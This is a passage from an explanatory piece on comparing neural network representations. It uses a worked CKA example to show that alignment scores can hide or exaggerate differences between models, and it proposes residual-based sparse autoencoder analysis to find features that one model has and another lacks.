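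| Both use one instrument but have different general objectives | Differences shrink with size | Neighbours still converge | Lasting differences follow the objectives |
| Researchers add a model trained on colour photographs | It joins the others as far as its information allows | It shares their neighbourhoods | It may belong to a separate cluster |

The middle row is the best test because both models receive the same information, so any difference between them must have another cause. For example, contrastive training and masking can favour opposite groupings of crops and bare soil. If the two models still grouped these differently after becoming much larger, that would support the Umwelt hypothesis. If they came to group them the same way, the similarity would be hard to explain by an overlap in their objectives.

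### What alignment scores leave out

Neither side has to deny that models have unfamiliar features. Suppose two models each represent items along 15 independent directions. Both have the same three strong directions, each with a variance of 4. The other twelve have a variance of 1 each and are unrelated to anything in the other model. For independent directions like these, the sums in the formula for CKA reduce to sums of squared variances, $3 \times 4^2 = 48$ for the shared directions and $12 \times 1^2 = 12$ for the private ones:

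$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{48}{48+12} = 0.8$$

The models would look strongly aligned, although four fifths of each one's directions have no counterpart in the other. A gap of 0.2 can leave room for twelve of these foreign directions, and a gap of 0.1 would still leave room for five. Using CKA, Koepke and colleagues found that alignment between language and vision models reached 83% to 92% of the level between vision models, which also leaves room for foreign directions.

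However, a low score doesn't prove that either model represents something foreign to the other, because two models can make the same distinctions but weight them differently. If both represent only colour and shape, but one gives colour a variance of 4 and shape a variance of 1 while the other does the reverse, their CKA score is $8/17$, or about 0.47.

Alignment also doesn't show what the shared states represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that alignment measures cannot solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a state responds to both larvae and capacitors, it might represent larvae and be wrong about capacitors, or represent "larva or capacitor" and be right in both cases. Perfect alignment between two electric fish would give us no reason to choose one description over the other.

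To look for foreign features, researchers would have to examine the part of a model's activity that it doesn't share with the model it is compared to. They could use a vision model's embeddings to predict as much as possible of a spectrum model's activity for the same galaxies, subtract the prediction and fit a sparse autoencoder to the remainder. Some of the resulting features would be noise or effects of the instrument, as with the unannotated features of cell models.

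A feature that some models lack may still be familiar to specialists. In a galaxy's spectrum, for example, the stars' motions broaden the dark absorption lines, while a single image reveals little about those motions. A feature for line width might therefore be missing from every vision model in the comparison, but astronomers have measured the quantity for decades and call it velocity dispersion.
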